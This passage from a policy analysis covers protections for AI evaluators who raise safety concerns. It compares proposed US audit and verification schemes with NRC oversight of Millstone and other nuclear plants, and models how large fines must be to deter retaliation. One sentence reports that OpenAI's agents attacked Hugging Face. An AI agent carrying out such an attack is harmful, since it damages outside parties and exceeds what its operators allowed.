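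The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the outside audits in one proposed federal blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for certifying that a model is safe, but much less so for auditing speak-up requirements. Employers have used surveys and interviews for decades, and the NRC has obtained both surveys and independent oversight at nuclear plants, including Millstone. Judging whether a technical answer is any good is harder.

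Few firms could do a whole outside audit alone. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on compliance reviews but poorly on knowledge of frontier AI, while specialists such as METR and Apollo Research have the knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews, so the paper suggests combining the two. Law firms are good at interviewing, and attorney-client privilege may let the company keep their findings confidential. That helps the company, but staff who want to know whether anyone listened may never see the findings.

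### Why staff may hold back from an auditor

Homewood and colleagues list several reasons an employee may be no franker with an auditor than with her manager. She may fear reprisals from managers or colleagues, want to protect her pay, or think that nothing will change. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, she may worry that answering an outsider's questions would breach it. The company also has a legal worry, because a record showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence in court.

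They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections, and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell the reviewer. The explanation costs nothing, so an auditor can learn something from a company's refusal to give it.

Any law that requires an audit should protect staff for what they tell the auditor. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee may safely report a danger, and an outside auditor is not obviously among them. Senator Grassley's bill doesn't list auditors either. An evaluator could therefore lose her job for answering an auditor's questions truthfully and find that neither measure protects her.

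The FRONTIER Act shows how audit rules can make this problem worse. It would give auditors access to a company's personnel, but the company could require the auditors to work on its premises and could restrict how they take, copy or remove notes. Those restrictions make sense for model designs, but if a company applied them to interviews, it could end up holding the auditors' notes of what its staff said about it. The audit report would also have to list "the personnel involved in the audit". This presumably means the auditor's own people, but employees worried about being named would want Congress to make that clear.

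### Payment and missing sanctions

The audited company usually pays the auditor and can hire another one next year. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may write more favorable reports to keep large clients, and that small audit firms depend on those clients most. An auditor that also sells model evaluations to the developer has a second reason to be lenient. But an auditor known for missing problems loses the reputation that makes its approval worth buying.

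Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think competition among verifiers can help. The bill would have the Under Secretary license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers, so the license would apply to the verifiers, not the developers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world results. *Certified Safe* had doubted that such a market could exist, because a few developers starting a few projects a year would give private regulators too little work. It also expected those regulators not to share what they learned with one another.

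The bill bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and from hiring an audit firm if either company has a financial interest in the other. A verification organization could lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to be too risky, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That exception gives it a good reason to report problems in writing. But because its license depends on whether the models are safe enough, an organization that overlooked a team's failure to speak up would risk nothing until a model failed. Developers would also still choose their own reviewers. The Under Secretary could instead assign reviewers and pay them from fees. The bill already charges developers fees to cover the cost of registration.

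Auditors also can't fine anyone or stop a release. A company can agree in advance to delay certain steps until it has fixed what the auditor finds, the strongest response Homewood and colleagues consider, but it can also change its mind. A legal penalty is firmer. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If a developer's framework set a deadline for answering safety objections, a developer that answered one 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. The auditor would report the breach, and the government could punish it without a licensing regime.

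### What the current schemes would look at

None of the laws and proposals below clearly requires an outsider to check whether staff feel free to object, though some could lead to such a check.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Would a reviewer have to examine staff concerns? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits of developers from 2028 | Probably only if the developer's own framework makes promises about them |
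| California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state approves | Depends largely on each body's plan |
| California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Registration of AI auditors | No, because it regulates the auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | A check that large developers follow their frameworks | Only if the framework makes promises about them |
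| FRONTIER Act, verification | An assessment of the largest developers at least every six months | Not by name, but "governance policies and practices" could include them |
| White House accord | Internal controls and external auditors at six companies | Depends on what each company asks its auditor to check |
| Proposed self-regulatory body | Rules that the industry would write for itself | Depends on the rules |

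The FRONTIER Act's verification scheme comes closest. It covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and it gives reviewers access to staff as well as records. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including their internal governance, and could use that authority to require by regulation a concerns program with deadlines for answers, which the reviewers could then check.

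The FRONTIER Act does little for employees who speak up. None of its nine sections is about whistleblowers. The June draft it came from, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section on retaliation directly after the one on outside verification. The sponsors split up that draft, so the retaliation section may survive in another bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could report a critical safety incident confidentially through a channel open to the public, but the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports and could choose whether to review the employee's. An objection to a test that has not yet gone wrong would not count as an incident.

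The FRONTIER Act would work much better alongside Senator Grassley's bill. The Act would make it a federal violation for a developer to depart from its own framework, and the bill would protect reports of that violation.

### What would happen to the state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Its sponsors want one national standard, which Representative Scott Peters contrasts with "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would displace Illinois's audits, possibly before the first one took place. If Congress had passed it in early 2027, the first federal audits would have been due about a year later, so the delay might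 have been short.

SB 53's ban on retaliation has a fair chance of surviving, because protecting whistleblowers is not one of the three areas. Its transparency rules would probably not survive. Employees would then have to report breaches of the federal framework duty and rely on state law to protect them.

Labor unions objected to preemption from the start. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to restrict what states can do, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The bill may be moving closer to her position. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Trahan's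 Republican co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

Under that version, Illinois could keep its audits if they were at least as strict as the federal ones, and could add a staff survey. Such a state experiment would be worthwhile because nobody yet knows whether AI evaluators will talk to an auditor.

California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would give the developer a defense if someone sued over an injury, so developers would have an incentive to accept audits even without a licensing requirement. But unless the private body had looked for reports from the developer's own evaluators, the developer could use its certificate against people hurt by a fault those evaluators had reported. Another California bill, AB 1405, as drafted the same year, would have auditors enroll with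 a state agency, where anyone could report their misconduct. An evaluator could at least complain to the agency if an auditor shared her confidential interview with her manager.

### The accord and the self-regulatory body

The September 29 accord could put auditors into six companies without action by Congress. It is voluntary, so the companies decide how much the auditors see. They could include the handling of staff concerns among the internal controls they have promised, and publish the auditor's findings. A company that announced an independent audit and then kept the auditor away from its staff would face little more than embarrassment if that became public, and possibly a claim of deceptive business practices if it had told customers that the auditor had access to staff.

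The White House has also reportedly considered a self-regulatory body for AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. It can also bar individuals from the business, much as the NRC can exclude a manager from nuclear work. Member firms help fund it and choose part of its board, so critics can accuse it of being captured by the industry. That is one reason a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

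The financial model is weaker evidence for doing without a license than it appears. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to the industry's self-regulatory body, so expulsion puts them out of that business. If AI developers had to join a similar body to train frontier models, membership would be a license that the industry administered. If membership were voluntary, a company could resign when examiners asked to interview its evaluators.

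## Did the nuclear tools work because of the license?

All three reactors at Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, had operating licenses throughout the years when managers there punished people for raising safety concerns. The NRC inspected the plant, cited the company for violations and took serious enforcement action, but the problems continued. In October 1996 the agency ordered that no Millstone reactor could restart until the company had a plan for handling staff concerns and had hired outsiders to watch it carry out the plan.

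By the NRC's account, the workplace then got much better. But the order combined a halt, an outside monitor, public meetings and a long list of corrections, so it isn't obvious which of them caused the improvement. If the company changed because the NRC could keep its reactors shut, a court settlement or an outside audit modeled on the nuclear tools would lack what made them effective. Much of the nuclear approach would work on AI developers without a license if the improvement came mostly from the monitor and the publicity.

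### What the company already knew

Northeast Utilities, which ran Millstone through a subsidiary, knew from its own reviews what was wrong. In August 1991, one of its task groups blamed the trouble on a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. A contractor reported in May 1995 that the culture of the 1980s had not entirely gone, and a company assessment in January 1996 repeated many of the same complaints. An NRC review group then examined files going back to 1985 and concluded in September 1996 that Millstone did not tolerate dissenting views. NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) states that "none of the findings of the team were new."

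So the company had a correct diagnosis of its problems for five years and did little to fix them. That counts against the idea that an audit alone will fix a workplace, although no outside monitor followed up on Millstone's early reports.

The NRC's licensing power did not ensure a quick response either. A nuclear advisory council for the State of Connecticut faulted both the company and the NRC for failing to respond promptly to employees' concerns. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in the local newspaper The Day, reports that the NRC was at first reluctant to conclude that the many problems added up to something serious, and that it cracked down hard only after pressure from the media and politicians grew. If that is right, publicity mattered partly because it pushed the regulator to act. An agency that licensed AI developers could also leave its powers unused for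 years.

### A halt the company could not end

NRC records show that the company shut down the three reactors, although The Day writes that the NRC closed them. The company stopped Unit 1 in November 1995 for planned refueling, Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might clog valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 that March because some valves did not meet NRC requirements.

In June 1996 the NRC put the station in the worst category of its watch list, which meant that the company could not restart the reactors without the Commissioners' authorization. The October order made the treatment of staff one of the problems the company had to fix before restarting. Because the restart already needed its approval, the NRC could add this condition without having to argue that fear among staff justified closing a working plant.

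The halt cost an estimated $700 million in lost sales over the 27 months that Unit 3 was out, assuming a price of $30 per megawatt-hour. A reactor of about 1,150 megawatts, roughly the size of Unit 3, produces 27,600 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $830,000 at that price.

Much of that time went to design problems rather than staff concerns. The company had largely finished setting up its staff programs by January 1998, and NRC inspectors were still checking the plant in April, so the speak-up condition may not have delayed the restart. But the company could not have known that in 1996, so it still had a strong reason to keep staff concerns from delaying the restart.

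The US government had a similar opportunity during its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, but it does not appear to have asked for a staff survey.

### What the outside monitor did

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants as its monitor, subject to NRC approval. No one who had worked on Millstone could join the team. The company and the consultants both certified under oath that the team was financially independent, and NRC staff interviewed each member by telephone. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for a year after the order ended, so it could not expect to win more business with a flattering report. It also had to give its findings to the company and the agency in parallel, according to an NRC announcement of the order, so the company could not soften them first.

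Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and another 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group. It asked whether they would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them. It then graded the plant on twelve features of a strong safety culture, on a scale from red to green. Red or "yellow minus" meant the plant wasn't ready to restart. The consultants also read case files, sat in on meetings and investigated some retaliation complaints themselves.

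Little Harbor was a strict reviewer. In May 1997 it told the company that its plan did not cover everything the NRC had ordered and lacked clear measures of success. In July it found that the company's new program for employee concerns was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in the program. By the following spring Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. The company had answered all but four, and Little Harbor was fully satisfied with 43 of the answers.

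The concerns program grew from three or four full-time staff before the order to about 25 by April 1998. Early that year it was receiving 20 to 27 concerns a month, or roughly one per staff member. Little Harbor remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" involved. An AI developer with a few hundred technical staff would need far fewer people, but one part-time ombudsman would not be equivalent to what the NRC got at Millstone.

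As part of a settlement, a judge could appoint a monitor on the same terms, because interviews, grades and a ban on future business don't depend on a license.

### Reprisals while the reactors were shut

In the summer of 1997, with all three reactors idle and the NRC watching, Millstone managers disciplined past and present members of the training department, which led to allegations of retaliation. They also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided this was inappropriate and reversed it. That winter, while NRC evaluators were on the site, the company transferred a maintenance manager out of his job. People who had worked for him questioned whether the move was proper.

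The threat of losing hundreds of millions of dollars did not stop a few managers from mishandling discipline. The license seems to have strongly motivated executives at first, and the people who ran the work groups only later.

The company responded with an Executive Review Board, a small group of senior people who examined proposed discipline before it took effect. They asked whether the action might be retaliation, and whether it might frighten other workers even if justified. If the evaluator's company had referred her move to such a board, the board would have seen the memo that cleared her managers and could have told them to explain the move to her colleagues first. Any AI developer could set up a board like this without waiting for a law.

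The formal penalty process was much slower. According to the NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999), the enforcement case over the valve contractors was still pending in January 1999, about a year and a half after the events. The company had reversed the discipline and created the board long before then.

### Reading Millstone's numbers

In 1997 the NRC received more allegations about Millstone than about any other nuclear plant site. The agency's staff did not see this as a sign of failure, partly because managers were urging people to speak up and partly because workers were taking many more concerns to the company than to the government.

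| Period | Concerns taken to the company | Allegations to the NRC | Company concerns for each NRC allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 2.7 |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 4.7 |

The ratio in the last column is similar to the comparison the NRC proposed in 1997 for identifying workplaces where employees are afraid to speak up, and it improved. The share of closed NRC allegations that proved correct fell from 28 percent to 20 percent, while investigators substantiated about 55 percent of the concerns that went to the company in each year. So the extra concerns in 1997 were not mostly trivial or mistaken.

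Other explanations for the extra concerns are less encouraging. Workers raise more concerns at a plant full of contractors doing repairs than at a quiet one, whatever the culture, and NRC staff noted that other recovering plants had kept drawing allegations for this reason. Ruling this out would require the number of people on site each month. The discipline cases of 1997 may also have prompted some of the extra concerns.

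Another indicator improved partly because the company changed its definition. In mid-1997 the company listed 33 "focus areas", meaning parts of the organization where staff might be afraid to speak. By March 1998 it listed only nine, but it had stopped adding new problems that it caught early and had started work on. After looking closely at the indicator, NRC staff found the new approach acceptable but said the count might no longer be useful. An AI developer could just as easily lower its own count of open concerns by changing the definition.

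Callan warned in 1997 that any single piece of data about a work environment is ambiguous, and that only the whole set can show deterioration. The same caution applies to national totals of allegations, chilling-effect letters or proven retaliation cases. More letters in a year could mean worse plants or a more alert agency, and proven cases could fall because managers improved or because investigations weakened.

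Surveys are better evidence because they reach people who have not complained. Millstone's workers rated their supervisors and managers from 1 to 8. The average was 4.71 in November 1996, 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997, so almost all the improvement came in the first seven months. Little Harbor began its first round of interviews only in June 1997, and the NRC did not approve its oversight plan until July, so outside monitoring can't explain much of that early improvement. New senior managers had arrived in late 1996, and the company had started on its own plan in February 1997.

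But the company ran these surveys itself, and workers may have described their bosses too favorably because they wanted the plant to reopen. Little Harbor's interviews are a useful check, since workers had less reason to please an outsider.

### After the restart

In May 1998 the Commission accepted that the company had made enough progress on staff concerns, on condition that Little Harbor stay on as monitor. It authorized Unit 3 to restart on June 15, and the reactor started up in July. For the next several months, the company had much of what it wanted while Little Harbor was still monitoring it.

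The improvements seem to have held. NRC staff visited about every three weeks, did two week-long evaluations, and reported that allegations to the agency had dropped substantially. In a December 1998 survey that the company presented at NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999), 84.7 percent of respondents thought the site had a healthy environment for raising concerns. That is a good result for a plant with Millstone's history, but about one in seven did not say so, which could mean hundreds of people at a site with thousands of workers.

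The company also faced a real test because it was cutting its managers from about 126 to 58. Workers raised about nine concerns over the reorganization in December and one in January. A company official said most were about how the company chose people for the remaining jobs.

In January 1999 the NRC's staff recommended ending the order, while conceding that "there is still some fragility" in the programs. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, acknowledged that some critics accused the agency of a whitewash. The NRC's inspector general had just reported on how its staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and Jackson considered the issues potentially significant enough to demand lessons and corrections within days. One commissioner was mindful of that report but still voted to end the order (NRC, 1999).

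The company planned to keep Little Harbor for periodic assessments and to publish them. This meant dropping the one-year ban on further work. The NRC's staff did not object, because they thought the consultants had been suitably critical and local people trusted them. But from then on the company would be an ordinary client that could decline to renew the contract.

The months after July 1998 are also a weaker test than they look, because Unit 2 was still waiting for permission to restart, and a relapse at Unit 3 could have put that permission at risk. Surveys taken a year or two after both reactors were running would be better evidence of whether people kept speaking up once that pressure was gone.

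Some of the arrangements did last. Two decades later, the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, which by then owned Millstone, told the local newspaper's editorial board that the plant still had an employee concerns program, "as every nuclear plant has" (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). If he is right about the other plants, a program that no NRC rule requires has become normal across a licensed industry.

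### Which lever moved Millstone

The best explanation is probably that the halt made the company act, and the monitor made it possible to tell whether its actions were working. The company had been free to ignore its own reports about its staff for years, but it stopped ignoring them when the restart depended on it. While the reactors were shut down, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company still had to prove to the NRC that it had overhauled management and created a workplace where people could raise safety issues without fear.

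New managers are the main rival explanation. Northeast Utilities borrowed leaders from other companies for more than two years, and Nuclear Engineering International describes how Virginia Power, another utility, sent its own operations staff to coach Millstone's workers. The early jump in the survey scores fits this explanation well. But a company losing money on three idle reactors has an unusually good reason to replace its managers, so the halt may have worked partly by bringing in new ones. Board minutes from 1996 could help settle this. If the trustees decided to bring in outsiders before they knew that restart would depend on the treatment of staff, the license explains less of the improvement.

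The evidence that publicity changed the company is weaker. Little Harbor, the NRC and the company met in public near the plant about a dozen times, which helped local people trust the results. Elsewhere, according to Callan, the NRC barred a senior manager from licensed work for five years over the intimidation of an employee, and the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the agency announced the ban only in a press release. Plants train their staff on the NRC's formal information notices, not its press releases, so the people who most needed to know about the ban may never have heard about it.

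A better test would compare Millstone with a plant that had the same monitor, staffing and public meetings but was allowed to keep operating. If that plant's survey scores rose as fast, the halt would look unnecessary.

At Millstone, the NRC withheld something the company badly wanted until an outsider had checked how it treated people who spoke up. This tool was narrower than a license. The company had held licenses all along, and they had not protected its workers. A licensing agency can withhold something in this way whenever it likes, but a court or a customer can do so only when it happens to control something the company needs.

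### A letter to a university reactor

The University of Missouri ran a research reactor, which does not sell electricity to the public. On March 5, the NRC (2001) wrote to the university's chancellor about a "chilling effect" among the reactor's staff, who it said were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The letter followed an investigation that had opened the previous May. Investigators did not substantiate a senior research scientist's allegation that managers had discriminated against the scientist for raising safety concerns, but they did substantiate an anonymous allegation that managers had created a potential chilling effect.

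The evaluator is in almost exactly this situation. The NRC found no violation of its rules at Missouri, so under a system that only banned retaliation, the case would have ended there. Instead, the agency asked the university to assess whether its staff felt free to report problems, reconsider its earlier corrections, and present the results at a public meeting.

The NRC had already cited the same reactor in September 1994 for retaliating against two employees. The university took several steps to correct the problem, but six years later people were afraid again, and the NRC wrote that this put the long-term effectiveness of those steps into question. Formal citations against a licensed reactor had not produced a lasting change.

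The NRC's letter made no commercial threat, since the university had no electricity sales to lose and the agency proposed no fine. But it was much stronger than a letter from a member of Congress. It required a written answer under oath within 60 days, and it cited the agency's powers under the Atomic Energy Act, including the section on revoking licenses. Without the NRC's permission, the university could not run the reactor for its researchers.

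Unlike a state attorney general, the NRC could demand those answers without a suspected violation. One could test whether such letters work by themselves by comparing staff surveys before and after them at two sets of sites, one where the sender could follow up with an order and one where the sender could only publish the reply. A prompt reply from the university would not show that the letter worked, since people can answer a letter thoroughly without changing the workplace.

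### Watts Bar and Davis-Besse

At Watts Bar, an operating nuclear plant in Tennessee, the NRC used its milder tools in sequence. In 2016 it sent a chilling-effect letter to the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. It then issued a confirmatory order and later sought penalties for retaliation. The plant was licensed throughout, as Millstone had been before 1996, and the utility's electricity sales did not depend on what its staff told a monitor.

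The sequence suggests that the letter was not enough. The later penalties are harder to interpret. They would be strong evidence against the order if the managers involved retaliated after the corrections had taken hold, but weak evidence if the retaliation came earlier or if people complained because the corrections had made them less afraid to. The dates of the reprisals and repeated surveys of the departments involved would help to separate these possibilities. If the order worked, it was probably more because its terms were binding than because there was any real prospect of the NRC closing the plant.

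Davis-Besse, in Ohio, gives less support to the idea that licensing brings problems to light. In 2002 workers there found that acid from the reactor's cooling water had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone unaddressed even though the NRC licensed and inspected the plant. The reactor then stayed shut for about two years, which gave the agency the same kind of leverage over the owner that it had had at Millstone, but only after the damage had occurred.

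Whether a speak-up requirement would have prevented the damage depends on what the staff knew and did. If they saw signs of a leak and were afraid to report them, the plant needed a better work environment. If they reported the signs and managers put off the repair, then, as with the two OpenAI employees' warnings, people were already speaking up and the failure was in the response. The plant's own problem reports from the years before 2002 are the place to check which happened.

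## Would fines and damages change a developer's decision?

If fines could make silencing employees unprofitable, a government would have less need for the power to shut a company down. Supporters of alternatives to licensing expect that fines and damages, along with the publicity and legal trouble they bring, can change what a developer does. Supporters of licensing doubt it, because the leading developers earn so much that most fines would barely affect them. Much of this disagreement is about how large the penalties would be relative to those earnings.

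### How large a fine would have to be

Let G be what a company gains by silencing a concern, F the penalty for doing so, and p the probability that the company ever pays. The penalty deters a company that cares only about its average financial result if

p × F > G

so F has to exceed G divided by p. The probability covers every step from the reprisal to the payment. If half the employees who suffer a reprisal complain, and one in five complaints leads to a payment, p is 0.1.

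A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion is about to release a model. Its evaluator objects to the test setup, and resolving her objection would delay the release by a month, at a cost of $100 million. There is no dated memo this time, and the company fires her to protect the release date. If the company has a 10 percent chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter it. At 25 percent, the threshold falls to $400 million.

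The table multiplies each available sum by those two probabilities. To deter the company, the result would have to exceed $100 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Average cost at p = 0.1 | Average cost at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation, under California's Labor Code | $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Breach of a transparency duty in SB 53 | Up to $1 million | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Double back pay for 18 months at $400,000 a year, under Senator Grassley's bill | $1.2 million | $120,000 | $300,000 |
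| 3 percent of turnover, under the EU AI Act | Up to $600 million | $60 million | $150 million |
| For comparison, the NRC's maximum for one violation on one day | $372,240 | $37,224 | $93,060 |

A developer that was certain to pay both California penalties and the double back pay would owe about $2.2 million, slightly less than one hour of its revenue. LawAI expects that the $10,000 penalty won't deter any large developer, but suggests that a lawsuit by the whistleblower might. According to Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki*, workers who win under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can recover the value of stock options. If a court followed the same reasoning and awarded the evaluator another $2 million for stock options, the total would still be about 4 percent of what the company gained.

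Only the European fine could change a developer's decision, and only if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of paying the maximum. That seems unlikely, because the AI Office would first have to link the firing to a breach of the AI Act.

Delay weakens all these penalties. A company that values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today would count a fine due in five years at about 59 percent of its amount, which raises the $1 billion threshold to about $1.7 billion.

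Nuclear fines also seem too small to change an operator's decision. A reactor the size of Millstone's Unit 3 loses more than twice the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maximum daily fine in sales each day it is shut down.

But the power to stop a release won't always deter an AI developer. Suppose the hypothetical developer can avoid a month's delay by firing the evaluator who objects, each month of delay costs it $100 million, and a regulator has a 10 percent chance of catching the reprisal. To deter the firing, the regulator would have to hold up the release for more than ten months. A license helps more if it lets the regulator refuse approval until managers have answered the objection, because firing the evaluator then no longer avoids the delay.

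### What these sums leave out

The invented case probably exaggerates what the company gains. Managers can lawfully hear an objection, reject it and release the model on time, so a company rarely needs to fire an evaluator to keep its schedule. It gains $100 million from firing her only if she could otherwise have caused the delay, perhaps by persuading the board or a regulator. If a speak-up requirement gives objections more power to delay a release, it also needs larger penalties for retaliation, because the company gains more by preventing an objection.

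The company also risks losing money if the evaluator is right. Suppose the faulty test setup has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident that costs $2 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and forced pauses. The expected loss is $100 million, which cancels the gain even without a fine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company has since had to pause training and defend a lawsuit by California. An executive who saw this may take the next warning more seriously. But some of the harm from an AI accident falls on outsiders whom the developer may never compensate, and a purely financial calculation omits that harm.

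A lawsuit can also cost far more than the damages. The evaluator's lawyers could demand emails about the test, which might show that executives knew of the fault. An attorney general or an injured customer could then use them in a much bigger case. This risk gives the developer a strong reason to avoid retaliation, but also to settle quietly if it does retaliate. A confidential settlement would compensate the evaluator but leave her colleagues as uncertain as before.

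Publicity and recruitment may matter more than any American fine. OpenAI backed down over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity after press coverage, without a court order. Developers also compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a claim by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If that figure is roughly right, losing one such researcher in protest could cost the invented developer as much as the month's delay. Colleagues would also hear about the firing within days, whereas a legal penalty depends on someone proving a case years later.

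But few employees have that much bargaining power, and researchers with valuable unvested shares may stay no matter how angry they are. A developer could also decide that it would lose more staff by releasing models late than by treating one evaluator badly.

Managers don't personally pay any of the sums in the table. Suppose a manager protects a $500,000 bonus by firing the evaluator. The company's $1 million fine doesn't affect him much, but a personal penalty above $5 million would deter him at p = 0.1. Deterring the manager takes a smaller penalty than deterring the company because he gains less from the firing, but this advantage is lost if the company reimburses him.

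Unlike fines or damages, an injunction can take away the time the developer gained. If a judge ordered the developer to fix the test setup before release, it would lose the month it had tried to save. An order that only gave the evaluator her job back would not delay the release, but it would still matter to her colleagues, who would see that the developer could not keep her from returning to work.

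### Whether employers weigh the cost at all

This reasoning assumes that someone at the company compares the gain from a violation with the penalty. At Millstone, managers mishandled discipline in 1997, while three idle reactors were costing their employer a great deal of money. Probably no one had calculated that the discipline was worth the risk. A manager may punish an employee because she embarrassed him, or because he sincerely thinks she is difficult, without ever considering the law.

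Court records suggest that neglect is common too. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government. Employees who sued said that in most cases the company had ignored the problem they raised. By their account, it opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. These accounts are one-sided and come from disputes serious enough to reach court. Still, a company that ignores a warning and fires the person who gave it may be acting as much out of irritation as strategy.

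But employers as a group seem to respond to the size of a penalty. American employers may ordinarily fire workers for almost any reason. Starting in California in 1959, state judges made an exception for workers who act in line with established public policy, and later rulings extended it to workers who report wrongdoing or claim compensation for an injury. Only California had adopted the exception by 1970, but 42 states had done so by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) used this staggered timing to compare injury rates in states with and without the exception.

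They found the exception reduced workplace injuries by 11 to 13 percent. The effect appeared within a year and lasted several years. Before adopting the exception, states had followed trends similar to those in other states, and accidental deaths outside work did not fall similarly afterward. Safety inspectors also found less serious violations at workplaces outside construction, which suggests employers had removed hazards.

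Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect on injuries. Statutes protecting whistleblowers seemed to reduce injuries, but the estimate changed with the method, and statutes protecting workers who claimed compensation had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much money a fired worker can seek. The court-made exception allows punitive damages, which have no fixed upper limit, while most of the statutes offered only compensation or less. Statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than the others.

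This is good evidence that employers sometimes weigh the cost of retaliation. It also suggests that the lack of punitive damages in SB 53 is a serious omission. A fired evaluator in California might still be able to seek them by also suing under the older court-made exception, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. A jury that knew it was punishing a $20 billion company could award far more than double back pay. But the exception covers dismissals, so it might not help an evaluator whose company only moved her to another project.

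The results may not fully apply to AI. The exception protected both whistleblowers and injured workers who claimed compensation, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Injuries are also frequent enough for employers to learn what they cost, whereas the worst AI accidents may never have happened before. Finally, the benefit was larger at unionized workplaces, where a union could tell workers about their rights and help them file a claim, but few AI evaluators have a union.

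### What makes people come forward

In the invented case, raising p from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the necessary fine by $600 million. Raising p may be easier than persuading a legislature to increase the fine by that much. The value of p depends mostly on whether the person who knows about a problem reports it. To find out what motivates such people, Beri and Baker randomly drew 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each one, they used interviews and news reports to record dozens of facts, including the person's motives and what happened afterwards.

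At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in at least 43 percent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act did so in at least 40 percent. The fear was reasonable, since employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases. (The ranges reflect cases where the sources didn't settle the question.) Harassment was the most common form of reprisal, ahead of firing. It also leaves less written evidence, so a law that mostly deters dismissals would miss much of the retaliation.

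Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it. The period between the internal report and the external one is a developer's best chance to fix the problem or to silence the person who reported it.

The sample can't be used to estimate p because it includes only famous cases in which someone spoke up and succeeded. It leaves out employees who kept quiet and those whose reports went nowhere. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had known and stayed silent. They suspect that fame explains why only 13 percent of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. The retaliation rate could also be too high, because a reprisal makes a better news story, or too low, because successful whistleblowers may have been better at protecting themselves. With 30 cases, one person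 shifts every figure by more than 3 percentage points.

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites an earlier examination of 677 retaliation complaints, only 2 percent of which ended in a ruling for the employee. If p were 0.02, the invented developer's fine would have to exceed $5 billion, a quarter of its annual revenue. The true probability of paying something is probably higher because companies settle many complaints without a ruling, though some employees never complain, which lowers it.

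Regulators can raise p cheaply, at least for a while. OSHA had a rule of issuing a press release about a safety violation only if the penalty was above a set amount. Heese and Leonelli used this cutoff to compare places where a violation had led to a press release with places in the same state where the penalty was too low for one. After a press release, workers at nearby sites in the same industry sent OSHA about 15 percent more tips. OSHA then did more inspections and found more violations.

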